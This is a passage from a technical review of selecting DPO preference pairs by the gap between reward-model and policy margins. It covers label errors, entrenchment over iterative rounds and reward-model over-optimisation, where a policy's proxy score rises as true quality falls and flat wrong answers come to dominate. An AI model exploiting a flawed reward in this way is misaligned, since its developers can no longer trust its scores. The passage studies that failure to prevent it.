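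Whether a large gap points to the reward model's mistakes depends on how widely the true values vary compared with the errors. *A methodology for global validation of microarray experiments* makes this point about measurements of gene activity, where retesting only the top-ranked results gave a less accurate picture than sampling across the whole range. In the gap, the true values vary by (1 − c)T, which shrinks as the policy learns, while the errors don't shrink with it.

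### The winner's curse

Selection by explicit margin has a similar problem, which geneticists call the winner's curse. In studies that search the whole genome for variants linked to a trait, the variants that look most important tend to show weaker effects when another study measures them again. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) distinguishes between bias from ranking many candidates and bias from keeping only those above a threshold.

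Preference pipelines can do both. Pairing the best- and worst-scoring of five responses, as Meng and colleagues did, already ranks them. Suppose all five are equally good and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.71, so that the error in a random pair's margin has a standard deviation of 1, as in the model above. The best and worst scores will then differ by 1.64 on average, although the true margin is zero.

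This can happen even when scores are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when every estimate is right on average, the true value of the option with the highest estimate should still be expected to be lower than its estimate. In a correction to the paper's figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that this expected shortfall shrinks as the true values move further apart.

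But when pairs are selected by explicit margin, the reward model's errors mostly exaggerate how much better the preferred response is, and seldom reverse the order. In the model, an explicit margin two standard deviations out is 4.47, of which 0.89 is error on average, slightly more than in a large gap at c = 0. Yet the true margin still averages 3.58, with a standard deviation of 0.89, so the label is wrong only about 0.003% of the time. A large explicit margin is therefore evidence that the preferred response is better, at any stage of the policy's training. A large gap becomes weaker evidence of this as c rises, because the gap subtracts the policy's estimate of the margin from the reward model's.

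Bayesian adjustment, a standard remedy that Smith and Winkler propose, shrinks each estimate towards what is typical. In the model, this means multiplying every explicit margin by 0.8. The margins are then right on average, but none of them changes sign, so the adjustment doesn't correct any wrong labels.

A related correction that Forde and colleagues review, Tweedie's formula, is more useful for diagnosis. It estimates a true value from a noisy one without assuming any particular distribution of true values, provided that the noise is normal. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) gives a version with the noise variance written out. Applied to the gap, with E as the noise, it becomes

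expected E, given a gap of g = −var(E) · slope of log p(g)

where p is the density of gaps in the pool. The expected error is largest where the number of pairs falls off fastest as the gap grows. A developer can estimate that slope from a histogram of the gaps. The variance of the reward model's errors is harder to get, since measuring it takes some outside standard, such as human comparisons.

### Where the assumptions fail

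**Score scales.** Because the two margins have no common unit, c depends on their scales as well as on what the policy has learned, so a developer can change it without any training. Suppose c = 0.5, and a developer divides each margin by its standard deviation, as Huang and colleagues did for M_AP, then computes the plain gap with equal weights. The policy's margin would count for more, and most of the truth would already cancel out of the gap. The rate of wrong labels at two standard deviations would rise from 7% to about 20%.

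The value of c can also exceed 1, since DPO and SimPO can make implicit margins larger than explicit ones. At c = 1.5, the true margin enters the gap with a negative sign, so a large gap is evidence that the label is wrong. Pairs with a gap of two standard deviations are then less common, but 73% of them have the wrong label.

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a heavy-tailed one, where a large sum is usually large because one of its terms is enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies selection that keeps only items scoring above a threshold, where each score is a true value plus an independent error. If the errors have light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, raising the threshold raises the average true value of the kept items without limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than the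 true values, that average falls back toward the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises.

This removes the protection that the model gives at c = 0. If the reward model's errors had heavy tails, nearly all of the most extreme gaps would come from its large errors, and the labels on those pairs would be close to random. If only the policy's errors had heavy tails, the most extreme gaps would come from the policy's large errors, and the labels would be about as reliable as those on randomly chosen pairs.

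The available evidence suggests that reward model errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. A smaller reward model gave a similar result on random strings of tokens. However, they could observe only the scores and had to infer the tails of the errors from them.

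They are less confident in the assumption that errors are independent of true quality. Their theorems imply that stronger optimisation shouldn't be harmful when errors are light-tailed and independent, yet earlier experiments by other researchers had found that it was. They prefer the explanation that error depends on true quality. They also show that errors averaging zero at every level of true quality can still make selection fail if they are large for ordinary items and absent for exceptional ones. Something like this is plausible for preference pairs, since a reward model may well make its largest errors when two responses are hard to compare.

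The model's errors have no pattern, unlike a reward model's bias towards confident answers. Liu and colleagues warn that even when a reward model is accurate on average, optimisation can concentrate on regions where its error is systematically large. Ranking by gap can concentrate the selected data in those regions before training starts.

Suppose that 5% of the pairs in the pool compare a confident answer with a hedged one, that the reward model adds 2 points to the confident answer's margin, and that people on average prefer neither style. At c = 1, these pairs make up about 27% of all pairs with a gap above 2.83, and 45% of their labels are wrong. Unlike scattered errors, these errors don't cancel out in training.

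The reward model and the policy both began as pretrained language models, so they may have learned some of the same mistakes from similar text. An error that affects both margins equally cancels out of the gap, just as the truth does. If E and U have a correlation of 0.5 at c = 1, the rate of wrong labels at two standard deviations drops from 33% to 28%.

That makes the selected pairs somewhat cleaner but leaves the reward model no more accurate. When both models overrate the same bad answer, the gap is small and the policy seems to have nothing left to learn from the pair. This also happens with errors the policy has already learned from the reward model. A large gap can therefore reveal only errors that the two models don't share.

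## When the policy and the reward model disagree, which is more often wrong?

Reward models usually rank responses more accurately than DPO-trained policies do on chat data, but one set of experiments found the reverse on mathematics and code. Both results are averages over whole test sets, but a gap rule depends on how often the reward model is wrong on the pairs with the largest gaps, and very little published work measures that directly.

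### Average accuracy

A DPO-trained policy can be used to judge responses, because its implicit reward ranks any two of them. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) compared this implicit reward with an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. The two were about equally accurate on new pairs from the same dataset, but the reward model was more accurate on pairs from other datasets in over 90% of the experiments. Lin and colleagues also used each one to label data for two further rounds of DPO on a small Gemma model. The reward model's labels led to a 13.9% win rate against GPT-4, compared with 11.1% for the implicit reward's labels.

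Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a wider difference and looked for its cause. They used UltraFeedback to train each of six language models both as a reward model and as an implicit reward model. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the reward models were right 75.2% of the time and the implicit reward models 64.6%.

One suggested explanation was that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model behind it must also learn to write good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the solution is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit rewards distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, though the models behind them never produced a correct route.

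Sensitivity to wording is the better explanation. A reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. Raising one response's score therefore tends to raise the scores of its paraphrases. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one response can lower it for a paraphrase that uses different words. In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both reward models and implicit rewards to favour responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. When the responses were reworded, the reward models still always picked the right one, while the implicit rewards did so only about 2% of the time. Some large gaps will therefore come from the policy's sensitivity to phrasing rather than from an error in the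 reward model.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on whether they could match a response's style to a request. Each of its 1,097 test items has four responses in different styles, each paired with a prompt that suits only that response. For the open model Tulu 3 8B, the reward model picked the better of two responses 62.7% of the time, and the DPO policy did so 55.4% of the time. When choosing the best of four, they were right 39.3% and 31.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The highest score on the four-response test was 49.3%, from a prompted Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters.

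These figures don't mean that half of all preference labels would be reversed, because a pipeline that pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one labels the pair correctly as long as the first is better than the second. Language models wrote the benchmark's prompts and responses, so the figures might be different for real users' requests.

### Accuracy when the two disagree

If two judges rank a pair in opposite orders, exactly one of them is right. Let a be the reward model's accuracy, b the policy's, and d the share of pairs on which they disagree. Then

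share of disagreements in which the reward model is wrong = 1/2 − (a − b) / 2d

The more accurate judge is right in most disagreements, but its share depends on how often the two judges disagree (d), which their accuracies (a and b) don't determine. If the judges' mistakes are independent, d is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). The table applies this assumption to the measured accuracies, with all figures in percentages. The last column is only a rough guide because most of the accuracies are averages over several models and test sets.

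| Training data and test pairs | Reward model's accuracy | Policy's accuracy | Reward model wrong, all pairs | Reward model wrong, disagreements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, tested on the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 | 25 | 38 |
| UltraFeedback, tested on paraphrases and translations | 66.5 | 60.2 | 34 | 43 |
| UltraFeedback, tested on mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 | 38 | 61 |
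| Mathematics, tested on chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 | 50 | 51 |
| Tulu 3, tested on style | 62.7 | 55.4 | 37 | 42 |

The reward model is right in most disagreements in three of the five rows, but in every row its error rate is higher on the disagreements than on the whole pool. If the two models' mistakes are independent, this happens whenever the policy is right more than half the time. Disagreement with a policy can therefore identify pairs with worse labels than average, even when the policy is clearly less accurate than the reward model.

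This effect is weaker when the two judges make the same mistakes. In the first row, the pairs they disagree on have worse labels than the pool only if they disagree on more than 21% of pairs. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 43%.

The test labels contain errors too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a program that flagged 6% of labels as suspicious in UltraFeedback and 39% in HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Lin and colleagues used. These estimates could be well off. If they are right and the errors are random, the errors would shrink the measured difference between two judges by about an eighth on UltraFeedback and by more than three quarters on HH-RLHF.

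### Checkable answers, style and safety

The policies' advantage on mathematics and code seems to depend on whether the reward model was trained on the kind of task it is judging. When Razin and colleagues trained both reward models and implicit rewards on mathematics, each reached 97% on held-out problems. On a second mathematics test with different wording, the reward models scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%, close to chance. The risky case is a reward model trained on general chat that labels mathematics or code. Why implicit rewards cope better with that change is still unknown, and Razin and colleagues leave the question to future work.

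The Tulu 3 reward model beat the DPO policy on style in all four of RMGAP's domains, by between 5 points (reasoning) and 9 points (safety). Zhou and Li checked that the mathematics and code answers were correct and varied only their style, and their safety prompts are harmless requests that only look risky. So despite the domain names, the benchmark can't show which model is better at spotting a wrong or dangerous answer.

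Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on dangerous answers in *Targeting Misalignment*. They trained a policy and a reward model on mostly different categories of harm, then examined cases where the two disagreed. The policy gave a fairly high probability to a response about grooming trafficking victims, and the reward model, which had seen that category in training, correctly scored it low. But the reward model gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals, a category neither model had seen. The policy gave that response a low probability, possibly for reasons unrelated to harm. These hand-picked examples don't show how often each model was right, but they fit the results on mathematics, where the reward model was reliable on what it had been trained on.

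### The pairs with the largest gaps

A reward model that is right on 75% of the pairs in a pool could be right on only half of the tenth with the largest gaps, if it was right on 78% of the rest. Average accuracy wouldn't reveal this. To test for it directly, people could judge a random sample of pairs and a sample of large-gap pairs without seeing the scores. If the error rates were 15% and 33%, as in the simplified model with a fully trained policy, about 100 pairs in each sample would usually be enough to show the difference.

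None of the studies above ran this test. The nearest thing is Huang and colleagues' agreement check with GPT-4, which had no random sample.

*Less is More* offers indirect evidence. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) computed implicit margins from a lightly trained DPO model, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the 2,000 pairs with the most negative margins, where the DPO model's ranking contradicted the label most strongly. They did the same with a reward model's margins. The table gives the resulting win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4.

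| Training pairs | Summaries (TL;DR) | Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Policy opposes the label most | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Reward model opposes the label most | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |

Labels that either model strongly disagreed with were bad to train on. On dialogue, the policy's disagreement was a much stronger sign of this than the reward model's, which suggests that a policy's confident disagreement can be informative even after little training. But the labels in these datasets came from people or another language model, so the experiment doesn't show how often a policy is right when it disagrees with a reward model's label.

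A bad training result also doesn't prove that the labels were wrong. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that training on pairs with a high validation loss, which the policy ranks poorly, lowered win rates by 9.4%, and attributed this to the pairs being too difficult for the model. Deng and colleagues' results fit that explanation less well, because their model learned the pairs it strongly disagreed with as quickly as the ones it already agreed with.

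### What the correlations show

Deng and colleagues also plotted the margins against each other and found only a weak correlation on UltraFeedback between the reward model's margins and the policy's implicit margins. Some pairs with large positive implicit margins had large negative margins under the reward model. The implicit margins of two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, were strongly correlated. Both patterns held on other datasets, and Deng and colleagues used them to argue for a selection method that combines the two kinds of margin.

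A weak correlation means that at least one of the margins is a poor guide to the truth, but it doesn't show which. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation is 0.2 in the simplified model from the previous section. If it is low because the policy has learned little, fewer than 1% of pairs with a gap of two standard deviations have the wrong label. If it is low because the policy has learned a lot but makes very large errors, about 18% do. If the reward model makes the very large errors, half do. The accuracy figures make this last case unlikely, since the reward model would then be right on only 57% of the whole pool, but they don't distinguish between the other two. Deng and colleagues trained their DPO model on only 2,000 pairs, so it may have had little time to learn.

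The strong correlation between the two policies shows that implicit margins are consistent, but not that they are accurate, because the policies probably make many of the same mistakes. If all three models made independent errors, a correlation of 0.9 would require the policies to be right about 90% of the time and the reward model only 57%. Measured accuracies on UltraFeedback are instead about 65% for implicit rewards and about 75% for reward models. The two policies belong to the same model family, so the second adds little as an independent check.

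### Mistakes that both models make

A rule that selects for disagreement misses any mistake that the policy and the reward model share. They may share mistakes because they have similar pretraining text, the same base model (as in the Tulu 3 comparison), or the same bad labels in their preference data.

The UltraFeedback accuracies show how much such a rule could miss. If the two judges' mistakes are independent, the policy repeats 35% of the reward model's mistakes, and 15% of the pairs on which they agree are mislabelled. If the policy instead repeats all of the reward model's mistakes, the judges disagree on about 11% of pairs, and the reward model is right on all of those. Checking only the disagreements would then suggest that the reward model never errs, although 28% of the agreed pairs would be mislabelled.

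Real cases presumably fall between these extremes. The weak correlation in Deng and colleagues' plots suggests that shared errors did not dominate there, even though the reward model and the policies were all built on Llama models. But a mistake confined to one kind of pair, such as a confident answer against a hedged one, could easily go undetected in a correlation over a whole dataset.

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues treat agreement between the policy and the reward model as low-risk because they consider a strong base model's behaviour generally trustworthy. That is reasonable for tasks the base model handles well, but it doesn't protect against a bias the model picked up in pretraining. Preference training can also introduce mistakes. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives an example of a DPO-trained policy with a large implicit margin in favour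 of a label that looks reversed.

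## Does repeated training make the errors harder to remove?

A policy can also learn a reward model's mistakes from the labels it trains on, so a rule that checks for disagreement between the two will miss them. In this process, called entrenchment, the loss gives mislabelled pairs extra weight, the policy learns the error behind the labels, and the next round of training uses responses drawn from the changed policy.

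### Extra weight from the loss

DPO weights each pair's update by σ(−implicit margin). This weight is 0.12 at a margin of 2, 0.5 at 0, and 0.996 at −5.5, the policy's margin on the mislabelled Zulu pair. A rule that ranks by M_+ picks pairs like this one early, and they get about eight times the weight of a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a margin of 2.

Rafailov and colleagues describe the weight as higher when the implicit reward is wrong, but the formula defines the label as correct. They had good reason to include the weight, because without it the method could cause the language model to degenerate.

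*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains that every implicit margin is zero at the start of a DPO run, so every pair has a weight of one half. The Zulu pair's −5.5 comes from SimPO's implicit reward, and Meng and colleagues show that SimPO also gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks against their labels. This extra weight applies from the first step in SimPO, while in DPO it appears once training has moved the policy, or immediately if a developer starts a new round with an old reference model.

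Giving a pair a high weight doesn't guarantee that the policy will change how it ranks that pair. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that DPO rarely corrects pairs the policy misranked before training. Giving misranked pairs more weight than DPO does produced a worse model, and giving them less produced a better one. In the recommended version, a pair with a margin of −5.5 gets a weight of about 0.55, compared with 0.996 in DPO. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, this version raised a Llama-3-8B model's win rate from 48.2% to 54.7% and a Mistral model's from 20.6% to 22.5%. ArmoRM and GPT-4 had labelled the training data, so part of the gain may come from giving wrong labels less weight. The misranked pairs may also have been too hard to learn.

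If DPO rarely reverses the policy's ranking of an individual pair, then one bad label probably does little damage. But with a systematic error, the policy could become more confident overall without reversing its ranking of the pairs it trained on.

### A smaller gap with the error still there

The simplified model of true margins and errors can show what happens once the policy starts to learn the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the policy already reflects people's preferences fully (c = 1) but has also absorbed a share d of the reward model's error E. The implicit margin and the gap become

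P = T + dE + U

G = R − P = (1 − d)E − U

As d rises, the reward model's error cancels out of the gap, just as the true margin did earlier. The table uses the same standard deviations as before, 2 for the true margin and 1 for each error. All figures except d are percentages.

| d | Reward model's error as a share of the gap's variance | Wrong labels at a gap of 2 standard deviations | Pairs on which policy and reward model disagree | Pairs the policy ranks wrongly |
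|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 33 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 26 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 20 |

The last two columns show that the policy agrees with the reward model more often as its own rankings get worse, so a developer who tracked only agreement would think that training was going well. At d = 1, selecting by gap is no longer worse than selecting at random, but 15% of the labels in the pool are still wrong, and the gap no longer helps to find them.

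This table holds the policy's own error, U, constant, but training should reduce it. Suppose the policy learns half of the reward model's error and its own error falls by half. Gaps are then half as large, but the reward model's error still makes up 50% of their variance, and 33% of the labels at two standard deviations are still wrong. A rule that ranks pairs by gap would keep selecting these errors, while a check for gaps above a fixed size would flag far fewer pairs. The policy can therefore learn some of the reward model's errors and still become more accurate overall, misranking 11% of pairs in this example instead of 15%.

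### One error over three rounds

In an invented example, a policy can answer each of a set of factual questions with either a correct, hedged answer or a wrong, unhedged one. It initially gives the unhedged answer 20% of the time. The reward model scores that answer 2 points higher, although people would prefer the correct one. In each round, the developer samples five responses per prompt and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. If the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.5, a training round that reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of the unhedged answer by e^(2/0.5), or about 55.

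The choice of reference model determines what happens after the first round. Some developers keep the original model as the reference, and others replace it with the latest policy at the start of each round.

| Start of round | Reference model | Flat, wrong answers | Prompts that yield both answers | Policy-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | original | 20% | 67% | 2.0 |
| 2 | original | 93% | 30% | 0 |
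| 2 | latest policy | 93% | 30% | 2.0 |
| 3 | original | 93% | 30% | 0 |
| 3 | latest policy | 99.9% | 0.7% | 2.0 |

With the original reference, the gap closes after one round. The selection rule then ignores these pairs, and the policy goes on giving the wrong answer 93% of the time. With a new reference each round, DPO's implicit margin goes back to zero and the gap reopens, so the rule selects whatever mixed pairs remain and the error compounds. (With DPO and fixed labels, the policy could drift past 93% even with the original reference, because the loss keeps rewarding a larger margin.)

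Replacing the reference each round also weakens the KL penalty. If the reward model doesn't change, three rounds at β = 0.5 lead to the same policy as one round at β ≈ 0.17. This matters because Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the loss from optimising a flawed reward grows exponentially with the size of the reward error and with the inverse of β.

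You can't detect the loss of accuracy from the reward model's scores. In the case with the changing reference, if the hedged answer scores 0, the average score on these questions rises from 0.4 to almost 2.0 while the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 0.1%.

Retraining the reward model helps only if the new labels don't come from the old one. If the old reward model labelled the selected pairs, its replacement learns to prefer flat answers too. People could correct this preference, but they would need pairs that contain one flat answer and one that isn't flat. From 1,000 prompts, they would get about 670 such pairs in the first round and about 7 in the third, so the same annotation budget would correct much less in later rounds.

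Sampling more responses per prompt would find more of the rare hedged answers, but it can also add more errors to the training set. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) analyses this for iterative DPO on mathematics, where a checker accepts some wrong solutions. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem 1% of the time and produces a wrong solution that passes the check another 1% of the time. Half of the accepted solutions to that problem are then wrong. With 4 samples, the problem has an 8% chance of yielding an accepted solution and entering the training set, but with 64 samples it has a 73% chance.

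A real reward model's errors also won't stay constant at 2 points. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the problem worsens as the policy moves away from the text the reward model was trained on.

### What happened in experiments

Researchers first measured this kind of damage within a single round of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. As they optimized a policy against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called over-optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same type of curve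 fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a newer formula that also accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the most thorough test of repeated rounds. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the new pairs. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model and optimised a small policy against it with reinforcement learning. Over-optimisation shrank each round when they kept all the earlier preference data and restarted the policy from its original version. Among policies that had moved very far from the original, those from the first round ended up with negative gold scores, while those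 from the fourth stayed positive. But most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Policies that carried their weights over from one round to the next did much worse. They over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold scores were no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Matching runs that restarted the policy each time improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues link the failure to falling entropy, which means the policy's responses had become less varied. The invented example has the same problem, because the right answer almost disappears from the samples.

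This is the best available evidence that errors become harder to remove, because the policies failed to recover even though each round added fresh gold labels. But Wolf and colleagues tested only the repeated training loop, without selecting pairs by gap, and their policies were small, at 410 million parameters.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, also tested only the loop, without a reward model. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and ran repeated rounds of DPO. The preferred response always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, so the labels consistently favoured the trait. When each round continued from the previous one, with the latest model as the reference, the optimism grew, in some runs to an extreme, and so did a mystical, effusive tone. When each round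 restarted from the original model, the traits mostly didn't grow, and in the one exception they stopped growing after the second round.

In some of these runs, a simple count detected more change than a language model judge did. By the fourth round, the average sentence was far shorter, but the judge's coherence score had fallen only slightly.

Fine-tuning on a model's own text without preference labels was much less likely to strengthen a trait. In Roe and colleagues' runs on generated documents, the trait grew stronger in 12 of 270 trials. But those runs restarted from the original model each time, which may explain the difference, rather than the lack of preference labels.

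In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the win rate of ordinary iterative DPO fell from 28.7% in the second round to 23.4% in the third. Using an average of earlier models as the reference model raised the third-round figure to 31.6%, and learning how much weight to give each earlier model raised it to 38.8%. The drop is consistent with compounding reward model errors, but win rates alone can't show what caused it.

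*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that repeated DPO with a single reward model barely changed scores on mathematics and general knowledge, and did not systematically lower scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. This is evidence against a general collapse. It is weaker evidence against a bias in style, since a policy could sound too certain in conversation and still keep its scores on standard tests.

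Only Huang and colleagues tested gap-based selection over repeated rounds, in their three-round run with M_AP. Oh and colleagues also selected pairs within a loop, but without using the gap. Huang and colleagues carried the policy's weights forward between rounds, which Wolf and colleagues and Roe and colleagues both found to be risky, yet its win rates kept rising. Win rates can't rule out entrenchment, however. To test for it, they would also have needed people to check a sample of the selected labels in each round.

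### What can break the loop

Fresh human labels address the cause if the reward model is trained on them. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, training on the labels from every round worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of the same size. With the smaller reward models, it also worked better than averaging the reward models from different rounds.

With outside labels, disagreement can be a good reason to select an example. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) train a simulator by finding where a policy exploits the simulator's errors and collecting data from the real environment there. In control tasks, this cut prediction errors in the regions that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. They suggest a similar approach for reward models. A developer could approximate this by having people,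 rather than the reward model, label large-gap pairs, ideally in the first round, while the policy still produces both kinds of answer.

**Restarting from the original policy** stops errors from compounding, as both Wolf and colleagues and Roe and colleagues found, but it can't fix the reward model. In the invented example, a policy that restarts each time and trains with the same reward model returns to 93% flat answers. Wolf and colleagues also point out that restarting limits how far optimisation can go.

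**Regularisation towards the starting model**, or base policy, limits the damage in any round. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) examines how a proxy can track the true reward well on a base policy's behaviour but stop tracking it under optimisation. The paper proves that penalising movement away from the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and that a better proxy needs a smaller penalty. In its experiments, which included a language model, a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence often worked better than the usual KL penalty. The guarantee depends on how well the proxy tracks the true reward for the chosen base policy, so a developer who changes the base policy each round would have to recheck this each time.

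Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from the original model, but didn't measurably improve the gold score at that distance. The penalty also has the same effect whether the preference being learned is real or a mistake. In the invented example, raising β from 0.5 to 2 would hold flat answers to about 40% after one round, but it would slow the learning of a correct 2-point preference by just as much.

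**Early stopping** relies on over-optimization taking time. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, describe true reward as improving at first and then often getting worse. To stop near the peak, a developer has to measure something other than the proxy's score, which usually keeps rising. Stopping between rounds may also be too late. In the invented example, flat answers go from 20% to 93% in the first round, so a developer would have to sample and check the policy's answers during that round to catch the change.

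## Do selected pairs train better models than random ones?

If a selection rule concentrates a reward model's errors, models trained on the pairs it selects could be worse than models trained on random pairs. Researchers have compared several rules with random selection, with mixed results. Rules that select for a large difference in quality between two responses have done well, while a rule based on the policy's uncertainty mostly hasn't. But the win rates come from model judges, not people, and those judges may share the reward model's errors.

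### Selecting by the policy's uncertainty

Oh and colleagues ran the widest set of comparisons, using online DPO, in which the policy generates new responses throughout training. Over 625 steps, the policy answered batches of prompts, a judge model labelled some of the resulting pairs, and the policy trained on them. They tested four policies with up to 7 billion parameters. The judges included a small, weak reward model based on DeBERTa, a strong open one called Skywork, a safety-focused one called Beaver, and three GPT-5 models. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following.

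Following Muldrew and colleagues, the active rule combines the policy's entropy with large implicit margins, in either direction. It doesn't use the judge's scores, so it isn't a test of the policy-reward gap. Some of the pairs it picks will have large gaps because the judge disagrees with the policy, and others will have small gaps because the two agree.

The comparison covered 27 combinations of judge, policy and dataset, most with three runs of each method. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With the GPT-5 judges on UltraFeedback, random selection led in all three comparisons, by 4 to 7 points. Two of the three actively trained policies had win rates of 49%, so the judge slightly preferred the model they started from. On harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the judge,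 random selection led by as much as 19 points, although active selection did slightly better on standard benchmarks.

Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection, at 181 seconds per cycle of selecting and training compared with 9. Generating and scoring extra candidates takes up most of each active selection cycle. A rule such as M_AP, which ranks an existing dataset once, avoids most of this computation.

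The strongest argument for active selection is that it sometimes prevented a collapse in benchmark accuracy. The table shows every combination in which average accuracy fell by more than 9% under either active or random selection.

| Prompts | Judge | Policy | Change with random pairs (%) | Change with active selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
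| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | −11.54 ± 16.03 | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | −10.44 ± 17.88 | −0.68 ± 0.72 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | −9.44 ± 15.78 | −9.50 ± 14.57 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Gemma-2B | −9.63 ± 17.11 | −9.40 ± 16.83 |

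The standard deviations across runs, shown after the ± signs, are very large. In the first row, −9.55 ± 15.90 is what three runs would give if two barely changed and the third lost about 28%. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance in fragile models. That fits the harmlessness rows, but on UltraFeedback active selection had as many collapses as random selection. With so few runs, the difference could easily be luck.

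### Selecting for a difference in quality

Melikidze and colleagues got much better results from a different kind of rule, which chooses responses based on the reward model's uncertainty. One of these rules, DeltaUCB, picks the two responses whose difference in quality could plausibly be the largest. Another, DRTS, randomly samples two sets of scores from the reward model's estimates, then picks the best response under one set and the worst under the other.

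Melikidze and colleagues compared these rules with random selection and with three dueling bandit methods, which are algorithms that learn from repeated comparisons between two options. They used each method to choose pairs for the same UltraFeedback prompts, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set of pairs with DPO. The table gives the improvement over the original model in percentage points. They treat differences of at least 0.8 points as significant.

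| Rule | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| DRTS | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 28.1 | 12.0 |
| InfoMax (dueling bandit) | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| DTS (dueling bandit) | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| MaxMinLCB (dueling bandit) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

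DTS and MaxMinLCB found good responses, as intended, but they often paired two strong answers, and the small difference between them provided little training signal for DPO. InfoMax instead picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

More than half of the advantage over random selection comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses. The gains on mathematics are smaller (3.1 points for DRTS and 1.6 for DeltaUCB) but more credible, because the answers can be checked.

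These rules resemble selection by explicit margin more than selection by gap. In the simplified model of true margins and errors, a large explicit margin is good evidence that the label is right, regardless of how much the policy has learned. The separate language model that labels the pairs also adds some protection, because it can reject a bad response that the reward model overrates, unless it makes the same mistake.

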